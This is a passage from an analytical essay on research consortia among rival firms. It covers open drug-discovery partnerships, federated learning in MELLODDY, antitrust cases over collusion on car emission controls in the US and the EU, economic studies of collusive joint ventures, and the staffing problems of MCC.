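The sharing inequality shows when rivals might accept the argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies are each considering a $50 million test of the same target. The target has a one in ten chance of working, and a company would gain a $300 million advantage if it alone knew the target worked. Before the test, that advantage is worth $30 million on average. Splitting the cost saves each company $40 million, which is more than the expected advantage, so they share. If new research raises the chance of success to one in five, the expected advantage rises to $60 million and each company prefers to work alone.

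By this reasoning, pioneer targets were a sensible choice, because rivals should be most willing to share work on targets where they expect to fail. But companies should also leave as soon as a target looks promising. The partnership aimed for two successes a year, so progress toward that goal would give its members a reason to leave.

There is also a scientific objection, which is that when one shared compound fails, it is often unclear whether the target was wrong or only the compound. Bountra's own example was amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Companies had spent billions of dollars on it without producing a treatment. The FDA has since approved three drugs that clear amyloid: aducanumab in 2021, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Researchers disputed whether aducanumab helped patients at all, and the benefits of lecanemab and donanemab are modest.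 Still, some of the duplication that Bountra criticised kept work on amyloid going despite failures, whereas a single shared trial that failed in 2011 might have persuaded the whole industry to stop.

### What became of Arch2POCM

Arch2POCM does not appear to have run a trial. Four years after the proposal, *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery* (Lee, 2015) still listed patent-free proof of concept in phase II among the initiatives of Edwards's organisation, where Lee worked. Phase II is the stage at which researchers first look for a benefit in patients. The paper's only references for patent-free proof of concept were the founders' papers of 2011.

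It is hard to establish who declined to fund Arch2POCM and why, but Edwards described a likely reason in *A conversation with Aled Edwards* in 2014. He told Donner that when he tried to raise money for his existing work, governments asked why they were needed if industry saw the value, and companies asked why they should fund basic science. Some companies also thought that any gift to the public good would help their competitors, and Edwards admitted there was some truth in this. He was not talking about Arch2POCM, but each objection would have been stronger there, since clinical trials cost far more than laboratory work and bring the results closer to a product.

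The lack of patents was probably another obstacle. After a positive result, somebody would have to pay for much larger trials, and a company that did so with an unpatented compound would worry about cheap copies. In *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model*, Morgan, Roberts and colleagues (2018), including Edwards, acknowledge that this worry has made open science difficult to apply to individual drug programmes, but they think it is exaggerated. Regulators give the sponsor of a new drug exclusive use of its trial data for five years in the United States, eight in Canada and ten in the European Union, with longer terms for some drugs. This keeps copies off the market even without a patent. Morgan, Roberts and colleagues count at least 26 new drugs that companies had brought to the American market with this protection and no listed patent.

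They founded a company, M4K Pharma, to test the idea on a rare brain cancer in children. M4K publishes its results and files no patents, but other companies need its permission to use its data to get a drug approved. A charity owns all the shares, so no scientist or funder would profit. M4K therefore gives up exclusivity during research but regains some of it when the drug reaches the market. This design is more practical than Arch2POCM's. But M4K's money comes mainly from governments and charities, so it provides little evidence of what rival drug companies will share.

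Companies did support joint preparations for trials. The European Prevention of Alzheimer's Dementia programme (EPAD) had a budget of €64 million and 39 partners, according to *The European Prevention of Alzheimer's Dementia Programme*. It assessed the memory, genes and amyloid of people at risk of the disease, so that a company could invite only those who already qualified for its trial. Industry and universities jointly led every part of the programme, yet it seems to have ended without testing a drug. The partners could agree on how to find patients, but a trial also needed a company willing to test its own compound through a shared system.

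### Sharing the targets

Sharing went further in research on drug targets, which comes before trials. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which Edwards ran, began in 2003 with $95 million from GSK, the Wellcome Trust and Canadian funders. GSK scientists had suggested pooling the work of finding the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, because each company was doing it separately. The consortium publishes all its results and does not patent them. Its first goal was to find 350 human protein structures by mid-2007, from a list the funders supplied, and it delivered 465.

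In 2009 GSK proposed that the consortium also make chemical probes, molecules that block one protein so that researchers can see what it does. Each costs more than $2 million to make, and the consortium gives them away. A probe is much closer to a drug than a protein structure is. Lee's best example is JQ1, a probe that acts on a family of proteins called bromodomains. Within months of the release of JQ1 and similar probes from GSK and Pfizer, researchers had linked these proteins to leukaemia, heart disease and HIV infection. GSK registered the first clinical trial of a bromodomain drug in April 2012, and by early 2015 there were twelve.

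Lee's claim that the shared probes led to the trials is only partly convincing. GSK's scientists had advised the SGC on bromodomains before the probe existed, and GSK's trial came 16 months after the main publication. That is very little time to develop a drug from scratch, so GSK probably already had one under way. The effect on other companies is easier to believe. Lee points out that small firms registered nine of the first ten trials, though only three firms accounted for all nine. GSK had helped to publish research tools that its competitors could use.

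Other companies evidently thought such a bargain worthwhile. By 2018, C&I reported, nine had each contributed more than €5 million over five years. Janssen was on that year's membership list, although Springer recalled that it had once kept its search for targets secret. For the consortium, "hitting the jackpot" meant producing something that let a company such as GSK or AstraZeneca start a private programme. Edwards claimed that a dollar spent through the SGC bought at least ten dollars' worth of research, but most of the difference presumably came from public funders and from academics who would have been working anyway.

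In 2014 two more partnerships began searching for drug targets. One of them, the Accelerating Medicines Partnership, brought together the NIH, ten drug companies and several charities. Government and industry split its budget of about $230 million over five years roughly equally. It covered Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. According to *AD Informer Set*, one part of the Alzheimer's programme searched for new targets, and the other added brain scans for a protein called tau to two prevention trials of drugs against amyloid.

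Universities did most of the target research and released the data through an online portal before publishing papers on it. At the launch, the companies agreed not to use a discovery in their own drug research until the partnership had made it public. This removed the head start that consortium members usually expect, much as the SNP Consortium had done. Members could still influence which questions the researchers asked, and they kept any drugs they developed from the answers. In the other part, they shared a method for measuring whether a drug worked and kept the drug itself, as they had with the earlier Alzheimer's scans.

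Open Targets began in 2014 as the Centre for Therapeutic Target Validation, founded by GSK, the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) and the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute. At the launch, its interim head, Ewan Birney, called its "pre-competitive nature" critical, EMBL reported. Its public website combines genetic and other evidence to rank proteins by how likely they are to be involved in a disease. Partners also run experiments together and see some of the results before publication, which gives them a head start that companies in the American partnership don't get. They keep private their judgment about which of the ranked targets to pursue. The arrangement seems stable because a list of several thousand plausible targets is useful to everyone but still leaves each company with a difficult and expensive choice.

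*Open innovation and external sources of innovation* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues, 2018) lists 86 projects from the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a European programme with up to €5 billion in funding until 2024. The four projects with the most company partners, between 13 and 17 each, dealt with clinical development, medical research methods and training, and none searched for drug targets. The number of partners is a crude measure of companies' willingness to join, because a training project may need many partners and a target project only a few. But the pattern suggests that companies joined most widely when the result could not become a company's drug.

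### One model, separate data

Another IMI project, the European Lead Factory, had already found a way to use private material jointly without fully revealing it. Drug companies contributed about 300,000 compounds to a common library, and academic researchers and small firms could propose targets to test against it. Software called an honest data broker helped the two sides pick promising compounds while most of the chemical structures stayed hidden.

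Federated learning applies the same principle to AI models. A coordinator sends every company the same untrained model, and each company trains its copy on its own data, inside its own computer systems. Training changes the numbers that make up the model, and the company sends back those changes but not its data. The coordinator averages all the companies' changes, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends out the new version. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

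Usually a company with more data has more influence. If company k holds nₖ of the N data points in the project and proposes a change Δₖ, then

new model = old model + Σ (nₖ/N) Δₖ

The changes can reveal something about the data behind them, so companies may disguise them too. Suppose two companies with equal amounts of data want to change one number in the model by 3 and by 5. They privately agree on a random number, say 7. One adds it and sends 10, and the other subtracts it and sends −2. The coordinator averages 10 and −2 to get 4, which is also the average of 3 and 5, without learning either company's original number. Each company could still work out the other's number from the average, so the disguise protects companies from each other only in a larger group.

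Ten companies tried federated learning in MELLODDY, an IMI project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with a budget of about €18 million. They were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. The model used a molecule's chemical structure to predict how it would behave in laboratory tests. Together the companies had about 2.6 billion measurements on more than 21 million molecules. They shared only the main body of the model, which learned general features of molecules. The last part turned those features into predictions for a company's own assays. Each company kept its last part private, so none had to tell the others which targets it was studying.

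All ten companies got better predictions than they could from models trained only on their own data, according to results they published in 2023. The average improvement was modest, and adding more data helped less and less. The improvement was clearly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Companies run similar versions of these tests whatever disease they are working on, so they have more to learn from each other's results. These are also among the subjects on which they were already most willing to cooperate openly, as with the kidney biomarkers.

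Better predictions do not necessarily lead to better drugs, and a gain of a few per cent may not change which molecules a company decides to make. The companies also had to prepare their data in a common format and pay for a secure platform, which would have been hard to justify for a small gain without some public funding.

In 2025 AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began using federated learning on OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how drug molecules attach to them. Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined later that year. Public databases contain relatively few structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached, while drug companies have thousands of unpublished ones. AbbVie, Takeda and Johnson & Johnson's Janssen were all listed as SGC members in 2018, so they had paid to publish some protein structures while keeping others secret. The secret structures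 often show a company's own compounds, and a rival that saw them would learn which target the company was pursuing and how.

Companies in these projects kept their data private and shared only what a model had learned from it, which they could hardly have separated from the data before. The projects are therefore not evidence that companies now share such data. In the sharing inequality, A falls sharply, because a company that takes part no longer loses its data, only whatever rivals gain from a better model, plus some risk of a leak. Companies can therefore cooperate more even if they are no more open and their industry is no more mature. They would probably stop cooperating if the security failed.

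### Precompetitive for whom?

MELLODDY's results were precompetitive for its ten members, who could each use the shared part of the model. A small biotechnology firm outside the project could read the published paper but got none of the improved predictions. In *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development*, Barrett asks "Precompetitive for Whom?" and distinguishes who may take part from who may use the results. Only funders could vote on the SGC's first list of proteins, but anyone could use the structures. MELLODDY restricted both participation and use. Whether a project is good for competition depends much more on who may use the results, since outsiders can benefit from open results they had no say in choosing.

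Barrett's own answer relies on a convener, a neutral third party that brings the participants together and helps them agree on the scope of the work. He gives C-Path as an example and says it has benefited from a research agenda that changes with the science. His main concern about various conveners' neutrality is that their geographical or scientific scope is too narrow. This seems too mild, because a convener that needs its members' fees has a reason to keep the largest members happy, whatever its scope.

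The SGC, for example, received money for four or five years at a time, so its funders could regularly change what it did. It moved from protein structures to harder structures in the cell membrane, then to chemical probes, and by 2014 it wanted hospitals to test the probes on cells from patients. Edwards could choose projects without every member's agreement, which let the consortium study unfashionable proteins. But GSK seems to have had a good deal of influence over where the boundary of shared research was drawn. It had suggested the original consortium, pushed for the probes and was leading a new probe project in 2014.

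Public funders offset the companies' influence. Edwards thought many academics would have refused to work with a consortium funded only by drug companies, and that without companies the scientists would have pursued whatever interested them most. He called balancing the funders' expectations the hardest part of his job. The consortium's neutrality depended on having funders who wanted different things, which is harder to arrange than appointing an impartial chair.

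Some conveners now claim a much wider scope. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Conscience describes itself as a neutral forum and says its open-science programmes run from early discovery to clinical trials and patient care. That would take open research at least as far as Norman and colleagues hoped. However, a convener can run open programmes at every stage without rival companies contributing their best compounds to any of them. Conscience also says it does not aim to replace the traditional way of developing drugs.

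### Members come and go

By 2018 GSK and Eli Lilly were no longer on the SGC's membership list. Lilly had joined with Pfizer during an earlier funding round worth $48.9 million, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery*. It is hard to tell why either company dropped off the list. The commercial promise of bromodomains doesn't explain GSK's departure well, because GSK had its own bromodomain drug in trials from 2012 and was still leading new shared work two years later. It may have changed its strategy, or decided that others would keep paying for results it could use for free.

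A clearer case of companies withdrawing as a field becomes promising occurs within the projects, when the SGC's "jackpot" leads a member to return to work in its own laboratory. The member can stay in the consortium and keep sharing work on other proteins, so a membership list would not show this kind of withdrawal.

Drug companies briefly cooperated much more during the COVID-19 pandemic. Barrett records that they manufactured competitors' products and shared data without the usual contractual and legal delays. They did so because delay had become far more harmful, not because the industry had suddenly matured. Some of the legal obstacles that had held up earlier consortia for a year and a half turned out to be negotiable.

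## When joint research hides collusion: car makers and the evidence since 1969

Legal caution slows a good deal of joint research because rivals who meet to share results can also agree not to compete. They may agree when to introduce a technology, so that none of them has to hurry, or how good a product will be, so that none has to pay for a better one. They may also coordinate prices. The National Cooperative Research Act does not protect such collusion, but people who meet every month have plenty of opportunity for it. If a company undercuts the others, the group can also punish it by leaving it out of the next project.

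Agreements on timing and quality are harder to recognise than price-fixing because they concern technology, which the meetings are supposed to be about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two car makers both know how to build a better pollution control, and that fitting it would cost each of them $20 million. If only one fits it, that company takes $30 million of profit from the other. Each will fit it whatever the other does, because fitting it alone earns $10 million, and if the other has fitted it, following loses $20 million while refusing loses $30 million. Both end up $20 million poorer, with the same customers and cleaner cars. If they agree to leave the control off, each saves the $20 million.

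After such an agreement, neither company expects to win customers with the new control. The research fits the definition of precompetitive only because the companies have promised not to compete on it.

Mature industries are especially vulnerable to collusion disguised as joint research. When a few large firms have competed in the same way for years, the same conditions make it easy for them to share research and to collude. So a rise in joint research in such an industry does not by itself show that its firms have become more open.

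### The smog case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The department accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on such equipment from others, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The alleged conspiracy began in 1953, according to The Pop History Dig, a history website.

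The companies did have a joint programme, under an agreement of 1 July 1955. They licensed their patents on pollution controls to each other, and their engineers met in panels to exchange technical reports. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that, according to the government, they also used the agreement to hold down what they paid outside inventors. An inventor normally gets a good price by making buyers bid against each other. That becomes impossible if the buyers appraise the patent jointly, or if whatever one buys must be available to the rest on the same terms.

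The government's most serious allegation was that the car makers had delayed pollution controls. It claimed that for a year they had held back devices for controlling blow-by, the gas that leaks past an engine's pistons. It also claimed that they had told California they could not fit exhaust controls to 1966 models, and had changed their minds only because outside companies had developed similar devices. California law required exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two workable ones. In 1964 the state approved three for 1966 models, and the car makers soon had their own systems ready. They rejected the devices of two outside developers, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry.

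This sudden change is the most suggestive fact in the case, though a firm legal deadline can also make an honest engineering department work faster. The car makers argued that the problem was difficult. General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which the defendants filed jointly, reprints a government explanation that burning fuel with more air reduces carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel but tends to increase nitrogen oxides. It also reprints a 1971 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) statement that nobody had yet identified the technology needed to meet the 1976 nitrogen oxide standard. Both points are fair, but neither explains the dispute over 1966 models, since the companies met that year's requirements.

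The patent agreement may have slowed progress even if nobody agreed on a date. A company that invented a better device would have had to let its rivals use it, and drivers were unlikely to pay much extra for cleaner exhaust because other people breathed most of it. In the sharing inequality, the exclusive advantage A was close to zero, which made the work easy to share but gave each company little reason to do much of it.

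Nobody proved the allegations at trial. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months, and the government dismissed the jury without an indictment. The government and the companies then negotiated for eight months and settled the civil suit with a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties accept without a finding of guilt. States and cities objected because a judgment or an admission would have helped them claim triple damages. The companies refused to admit anything, and the court approved the settlement in October 1969.

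Later suits did not settle the question either. Justice Douglas recorded in 1972 that eighteen states had taken the same allegation directly to the Supreme Court, but the Court left it to the lower courts. In the private suits, the plaintiffs relied on the 1955 agreement and on loosely described acts of delay. They conceded that they did not have to prove any specific delay, according to a 1973 ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The claim that car makers kept working devices off the road therefore remains a plausible allegation.

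### What the decree prohibited

The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The ban on sharing was broad enough to cover useful research as well as collusion. The Justice Department later agreed to relax it, but the court set aside the first attempt in 1981 because the department had not published the required explanation of how the change would affect competition.

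The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved a year later, drew a narrower boundary. The companies could not agree to limit the development or sale of pollution controls, to delay installing them, or to restrict each other's decisions about dates. But an otherwise lawful agreement for joint research and development did not violate the judgment. The companies could also file a joint statement with a regulator, as long as they did not agree to stop any member from filing its own.

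The companies could still make some other agreements if they sent the government a copy. These included agreements to license future patents to each other, restrict publicity about research, and value outsiders' patents jointly. Anyone who asked could get a royalty-free licence to the patents the companies had pooled before the 1969 settlement. The order expired after five years, in 1987.

The judgment also required the trade association to give the EPA the reports that members had exchanged in the two years before the settlement. An appendix to the judgment lists them, and most look like ordinary precompetitive work, such as ways of measuring nitric oxide, cross-checks between laboratories, and the effect of humidity on a test result. Others were much closer to the market. On 17 December 1968, less than a month before the government sued, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors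 each presented its planned emission controls for 1970 models to the same panel. This doesn't prove that they agreed on anything, but a company that has seen its rivals' plans for the next model year knows whether it needs to improve its own.

### Tank sizes in Germany

Forty years later, European car makers had a similar problem with diesel exhaust. Diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides by selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects a mixture of urea and water, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. The urea forms ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but then the driver has to refill the tank more often or the manufacturer has to find room for a bigger one.

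Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met regularly in groups known as the "circle of five", according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. The Polish version of the official case summary, the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), records that on 25 June 2009 they settled on small tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres between refills, which for most manufacturers meant 8 to 10 litres. In 2011 they confirmed that they wanted to move to smaller tanks in the medium term.

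Tank size and range together determine how much AdBlue a car can use. A 10-litre tank that has to last 10,000 kilometres allows an average of one litre per 1,000 kilometres. If one company had used 1.5 litres to clean the exhaust better, its tank would have been empty after about 6,700 kilometres. An agreement on tank size therefore also limited how clean the cars would be.

The companies knew that more AdBlue would clean the exhaust beyond the legal standard in some real driving conditions, and they signalled to each other that they would not aim to do this. They also exchanged the tank sizes, ranges and assumed AdBlue consumption of particular models. DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021) reported that, in the Commission's view, this removed the uncertainty about whether a rival would exceed the standard. That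 uncertainty gives a company a reason to produce a cleaner car, for fear that its rival will.

On 8 July 2021 the Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing, because it had reported the meetings in December 2015. Volkswagen applied for leniency the following July and got 45 per cent off its fine. The case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. The Commission had also suspected the companies of colluding over particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that charge for lack of evidence, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*.

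The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for restricting technical development. It found no coordination of prices, costs or quantities, and reduced every fine by 20 per cent because the case was new. However, the European treaties had long listed limits on technical development among their examples of forbidden agreements. The companies could hardly have thought such an agreement was safe, though they might reasonably have been surprised by the size of the penalty.

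EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* noted that all of the companies acknowledged their part in the cartel. A company that settles gets a further 10 per cent off its fine, so it has a reason to admit more than it might in court. Even so, these admissions are much firmer evidence of collusion than there is in the unproved smog case.

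The cartel's effect on air quality is far less certain. The companies never adopted a uniform tank, and confirmed on 1 October 2014 that they could not agree on one. The real tanks stayed much larger than the sizes they had discussed. The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction "by object", meaning it was harmful enough in itself that the Commission did not need to prove its effects. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported that Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required. But the case did not establish how much cleaner the cars would have been without the cartel, or how many buyers would have paid for the difference.

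### Lawful topics in the same meetings

The German companies' cooperation on SCR also included work that nobody punished. Vestager said the cooperation had begun legitimately and helped bring the technology to market quickly, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021). On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department wrote a letter about eight other topics the companies had worked on together. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), says the department saw no reason to investigate any of them further. It is not a formal ruling, but it is unusually useful because it gives the department's reasons for each topic.

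Some of the topics concerned making the system convenient to use. The companies standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank so that any bottle or pump would fit, discussed quality standards for the liquid, and worked out how drivers would be able to buy it. None of this appeared to make the exhaust treatment less effective. To plan the supply network, the companies needed estimates of future demand for AdBlue, and the department accepted the sharing of these figures only in anonymous, combined form. Sharing model-by-model consumption figures was part of the cartel.

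The companies had also jointly developed the software platform that controls the dose of AdBlue. This work was closer to the unlawful agreement, because the dose determines how well the system cleans the exhaust. The department accepted it because each company set up the software separately for its own models. Each still had to choose the dose independently.

The department gave a similar reason for accepting joint specifications for SCR parts. These set minimum quality requirements, and each company could demand more from its suppliers. Each company could also still develop and sell a different system, although together they had decided to concentrate their joint development on liquid systems. Without that freedom, the decision might have kept other technologies off the market.

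The companies had discussed how a car should warn its driver that the AdBlue was running low. The department doubted that the warning affected which diesel car people chose, and thought that a common system could help people who changed cars. The companies had also prepared a joint position on future emissions laws, which was acceptable if they used it only to influence legislation and not to coordinate what they sold. Under the American judgment of 1982, much the same limit applied to joint statements to regulators.

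The same companies were therefore allowed to design a filler neck together but not to agree on the size of the tank behind it. Both were technical subjects, equally far from the sale of cars. The department mainly asked whether each company could still build a cleaner car than the others after the meeting. Calling the whole programme precompetitive would have hidden the difference between the two agreements.

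### Market shares and confessions

Two cases cannot show how often research ventures lead to collusion. Economists have looked for signs of it in the ventures that American companies registered under the National Cooperative Research Act.

In *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts used market shares to test whether joint research hides collusion. They expected honest research to raise the members' share, because lower costs would help them take customers from outsiders. They expected collusion to reduce it, because members would hold back output to raise prices and lose some customers as a result.

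Suppose that customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, and that three firms, each with costs of $40 a unit, decide how much to produce. In the standard model, each gets a third of the market and the price is $55. Two of the firms then form a research venture that cuts their costs to $36. If they keep competing with each other, their joint share rises from 67 to 72 per cent and the price falls to $53. If they use the venture to act as one company, their share falls to 55 per cent and the price rises to about $59.

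A fall in the members' market share is therefore evidence of collusion, but they can also collude without losing share. If the research had cut their costs to $25, they could have colluded, kept two thirds of the market and left the price at $55. Customers would have been no worse off than before the venture, but they would have paid $7.50 more than if the members had competed.

Duso and his colleagues combined the registered ventures with data on companies' market shares. They accounted for companies choosing whether to join, since a company already losing customers may be keener to find partners. When direct competitors were linked through a large network of ventures by belonging to several at once, their market shares tended to fall. Ventures between companies that did not compete appeared to make their members more efficient.

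This is good evidence that some networks of rivals have harmed customers, but it doesn't show which ventures were to blame. The result also depends on how well the statistical correction separates the effect of a venture from firms' reasons for joining it. The method would probably have missed the smog case, because the four defendants made nearly all American cars. If they had all delayed the same device, few customers could have switched to another maker, and market shares would hardly have changed.

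*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, by Eric Helland and Michelle Sovinsky (who earlier published as Michelle Goeree), uses a 1993 change in antitrust leniency policy. Under a leniency policy, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape prosecution. In August 1993 the Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel that the department was not yet investigating, and extended it to executives who cooperated. Collusion became riskier, because any member could now gain by reporting the others. The change did not affect the scientific value of joint research, so companies that joined ventures only for the research should have carried on as before.

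Helland and Sovinsky used data on registered ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, along with companies' financial data, to estimate how likely a company was to join a given venture. After the change, the average probability of joining fell by 34 per cent among telecommunications firms, 33 per cent among computer and semiconductor makers, and 27 per cent among oil refiners.

An honest company might also avoid regular meetings with rivals once one of them could gain by accusing the rest, so the estimate does not show that a third of the ventures had been cartels. It compares the years before and after a single date, so anything else that changed in the 1990s could have affected it. For example, the Act's extension to joint production in 1993 should have made ventures more attractive. If it did, the true effect of leniency was larger than the estimate. But changes in these fast-moving industries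 could have biased the estimate in either direction.

The two studies approach the problem differently and both find signs of collusion, which makes the finding more credible than one study would. They are not fully independent, because both use ventures that companies had reported to the government. Companies planning a cartel might have chosen not to report their venture, and both studies would then miss it. Neither study gives a reliable figure for the share of research ventures that hide collusion.

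### The cost of suspicion

Most of the joint research described so far shows no sign of collusion, and some of it was useful. If authorities treat every meeting of rivals as a possible cartel, companies may give up good projects along with bad ones. Chrysler made this objection in 1969, saying the government's charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, according to Time. Gordon Moore later said much the same about chipmakers in the period before 1984.

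Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of antitrust action can deter companies from collaborating even when their fears have little legal basis. He quotes European rules under which joint research is expected to bring new products to consumers sooner, and American guidelines, in force until 2024, that described similar benefits. The argument is convincing as far as it goes, because a company's lawyers share the blame for a project that leads to a fine but not for research that never happened.

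Chrysler's prediction is harder to assess, and events after 1969 do not fit it very well. In 1971 the EPA reported that car makers had significantly increased their research on emission controls since Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1970, and that their laboratories had reached lower emission levels. The decree prevented them from sharing confidential results during this time. The new law was almost certainly the main cause of the increase, but losing the joint programme does not seem to have stopped the work, and the companies might have been slower if they had still been free to wait for each other.

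Companies can also take some reassurance from the German case, since the competition department cleared eight of the topics it had examined. However, the first unlawful meeting was in June 2009 and the letter is dated July 2021, so an engineer who wanted to know whether a joint dosing program was allowed would have waited twelve years for the answer. The Commission had already published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but general rules are less useful than a decision about one's own project.

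Duso and his colleagues' results suggest that authorities have little reason to worry about ventures between companies that sell different things, but should look more closely at direct competitors that meet in many ventures at once. The leading firms in several mature industries fit that description.

### Warning signs

An agreement on timing deserves suspicion when it keeps a finished product off the market. The car makers were accused of this in the smog case, so the decree left each company to choose its own installation date. Other agreements on timing can be harmless. The Accelerating Medicines Partnership, for example, barred companies from using a discovery before its release but left them free to develop a drug as fast as they could afterwards. The chipmakers' common date for 300-millimetre wafers is harder to judge. They had a sound reason for it, but it would have been much more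 worrying if they had promised not to move early.

Agreements about quality are usually safe when they set a minimum and dangerous when they set a maximum. The German companies' joint specifications for parts set a minimum that anyone could exceed, while their agreed tank sizes worked as a maximum. The minutes of a meeting would probably have described both as technical standards. One test is whether the other members would complain that a company had broken the agreement by doing better. If they would, the agreement sets a maximum.

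An agreement not to exceed a legal standard is the clearest of the three warning signs, because it is very hard to find an honest use for it. Companies may need each other's help to meet a standard, but that doesn't require them to promise not to exceed it. Such a promise also deprives the regulator of information, since one company's better product is often the best evidence that a stricter standard is possible. In the 2026 dispute over whether AI developers may agree to slow down, the former antitrust official Roger Alford warned that companies could be liable for agreeing not to improve their products, according to a Clubic article that also mentions the German case.

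None of these agreements has to be written down or even succeed. The German companies only signalled that they would not exceed the standard, and they never settled on a tank. A lawful minimum can also become a ceiling if every member happens to stop at it, and an outsider would then struggle to tell whether each had decided alone. The Commission found out about the German case because one of the members told it.

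## When firms give the consortium what they do not want

A consortium can avoid collusion and still waste its members' money. Some research suits a consortium because every firm needs it and none would pay for it alone. But a firm may also give a consortium a project, an employee or an asset because the firm has little use for it.

Outsiders can easily confuse research that firms want but won't fund alone with research they don't want, because no firm does either kind by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $10 million and the result is worth $4 million to each of four firms. None would do it alone, but the result is worth $16 million to the group. If the result were worth only $500,000 to each, the firms would be right to leave the project alone, because it would be worth only $2 million to the whole group. A consortium might take on the second project anyway if a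 public body paid most of the bill. The kidney biomarker project was the first kind, since companies told the FDA that they went on to use the biomarkers extensively.

Weak contributions are a problem even when the project is good, because each member decides privately what to put in and shares in the whole result. Suppose each firm in a consortium of four can send either its best researcher or an average one. Sending the best would make the joint result worth $1 million more to every member, but the firm would lose $2 million of work at home. Each firm therefore sends an average researcher, although each would be $2 million better off if all four sent their best.

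A leading firm usually has more to lose by sending its best people. If its best researcher is worth $5 million at home but would add only $4 million to the joint work, the firm will keep her. Some of this reluctance is therefore sensible even for the group as a whole.

### Who went to Austin

From the start, member firms gave the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) what they did not want. William Norris, the founder of Control Data, recruited its members in 1982 by warning them about Japan's plan for a "fifth-generation" computer that would imitate human thought. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* describes how ten computer and chip companies each paid $500,000 to join, then paid more for the research programmes they wanted. The founders of MCC, which settled in Austin, Texas, expected members to lend it researchers who would return to their companies with the results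 after several years.

Bobby Inman, MCC's first chief executive, told Bivens (1985) in *People to Watch*, "There is always a tendency to send who's available, not who's best." He thought some members had "undoubtedly" offered their best researchers money to stay.

Inman turned down many of the members' candidates and hired elsewhere. By early 1985, six of MCC's seven project directors and about 60 per cent of its 188 researchers came from outside the member companies. Inman later put the share of outside hires at 90 per cent. *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability* (Cassiman, 1998) reports figures for 1986 that add up to about 85 per cent, taken from the main history of MCC, David Gibson and Everett Rogers's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* (1994). On any of these figures, the plan for members to lend staff had largely failed.

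It is less certain that the members were holding people back. George Black, MCC's first head of human resources, told Gibson and Rogers that too few of the members' candidates were good enough to direct programmes. Cassiman takes this to mean that the industry had few people suited to long-term research. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why companies would pay researchers to stay, as Inman claimed they did. His claim is more direct evidence that members held people back, but he had a reason to make it, since some members reportedly feared that his outside hires would dilute their influence.

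IBM and AT&T did not join MCC, apparently because they had little to learn from the other members. This fits the idea that firms with the most to lose contribute least. But both later agreed to share manufacturing processes with SEMATECH, so a leader may contribute generously when it wants something only the group can provide, such as a healthy supplier industry.

### Unread reports

MCC's outside hires were well qualified. In 1986, 46 per cent of its scientists had doctorates, and those scientists had an average of 15 years' research experience. But they did not know the member companies well, and the companies were slow to tell them much. Jerry Werner, a former MCC researcher, told Texas Monthly that members found it difficult to describe their problems in detail because competitors might hear about them. Washington Technology's *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994) found that researchers'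 own interests had shaped many projects more than the members' most pressing problems had.

MCC also kept its programmes secret from one another. Members had access only to the results of programmes they had paid for, and Inman said he would immediately send home anyone he caught gathering information about another programme. The journalist John Lannan reported that MCC severely restricted the exchange of information both internally and with the outside world, which he attributed partly to Inman's management style.

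Members made poor use of the research they did receive. Inman found that people at the companies were not reading MCC's reports. Laszlo Belady, who ran the software division, said companies often sent one of their own researchers to review MCC's work, who saw MCC as a rival for the research budget. Gibson recalled an employee of a member company in Dallas who wanted to discuss a report but could not get the money for a two-day trip to Austin.

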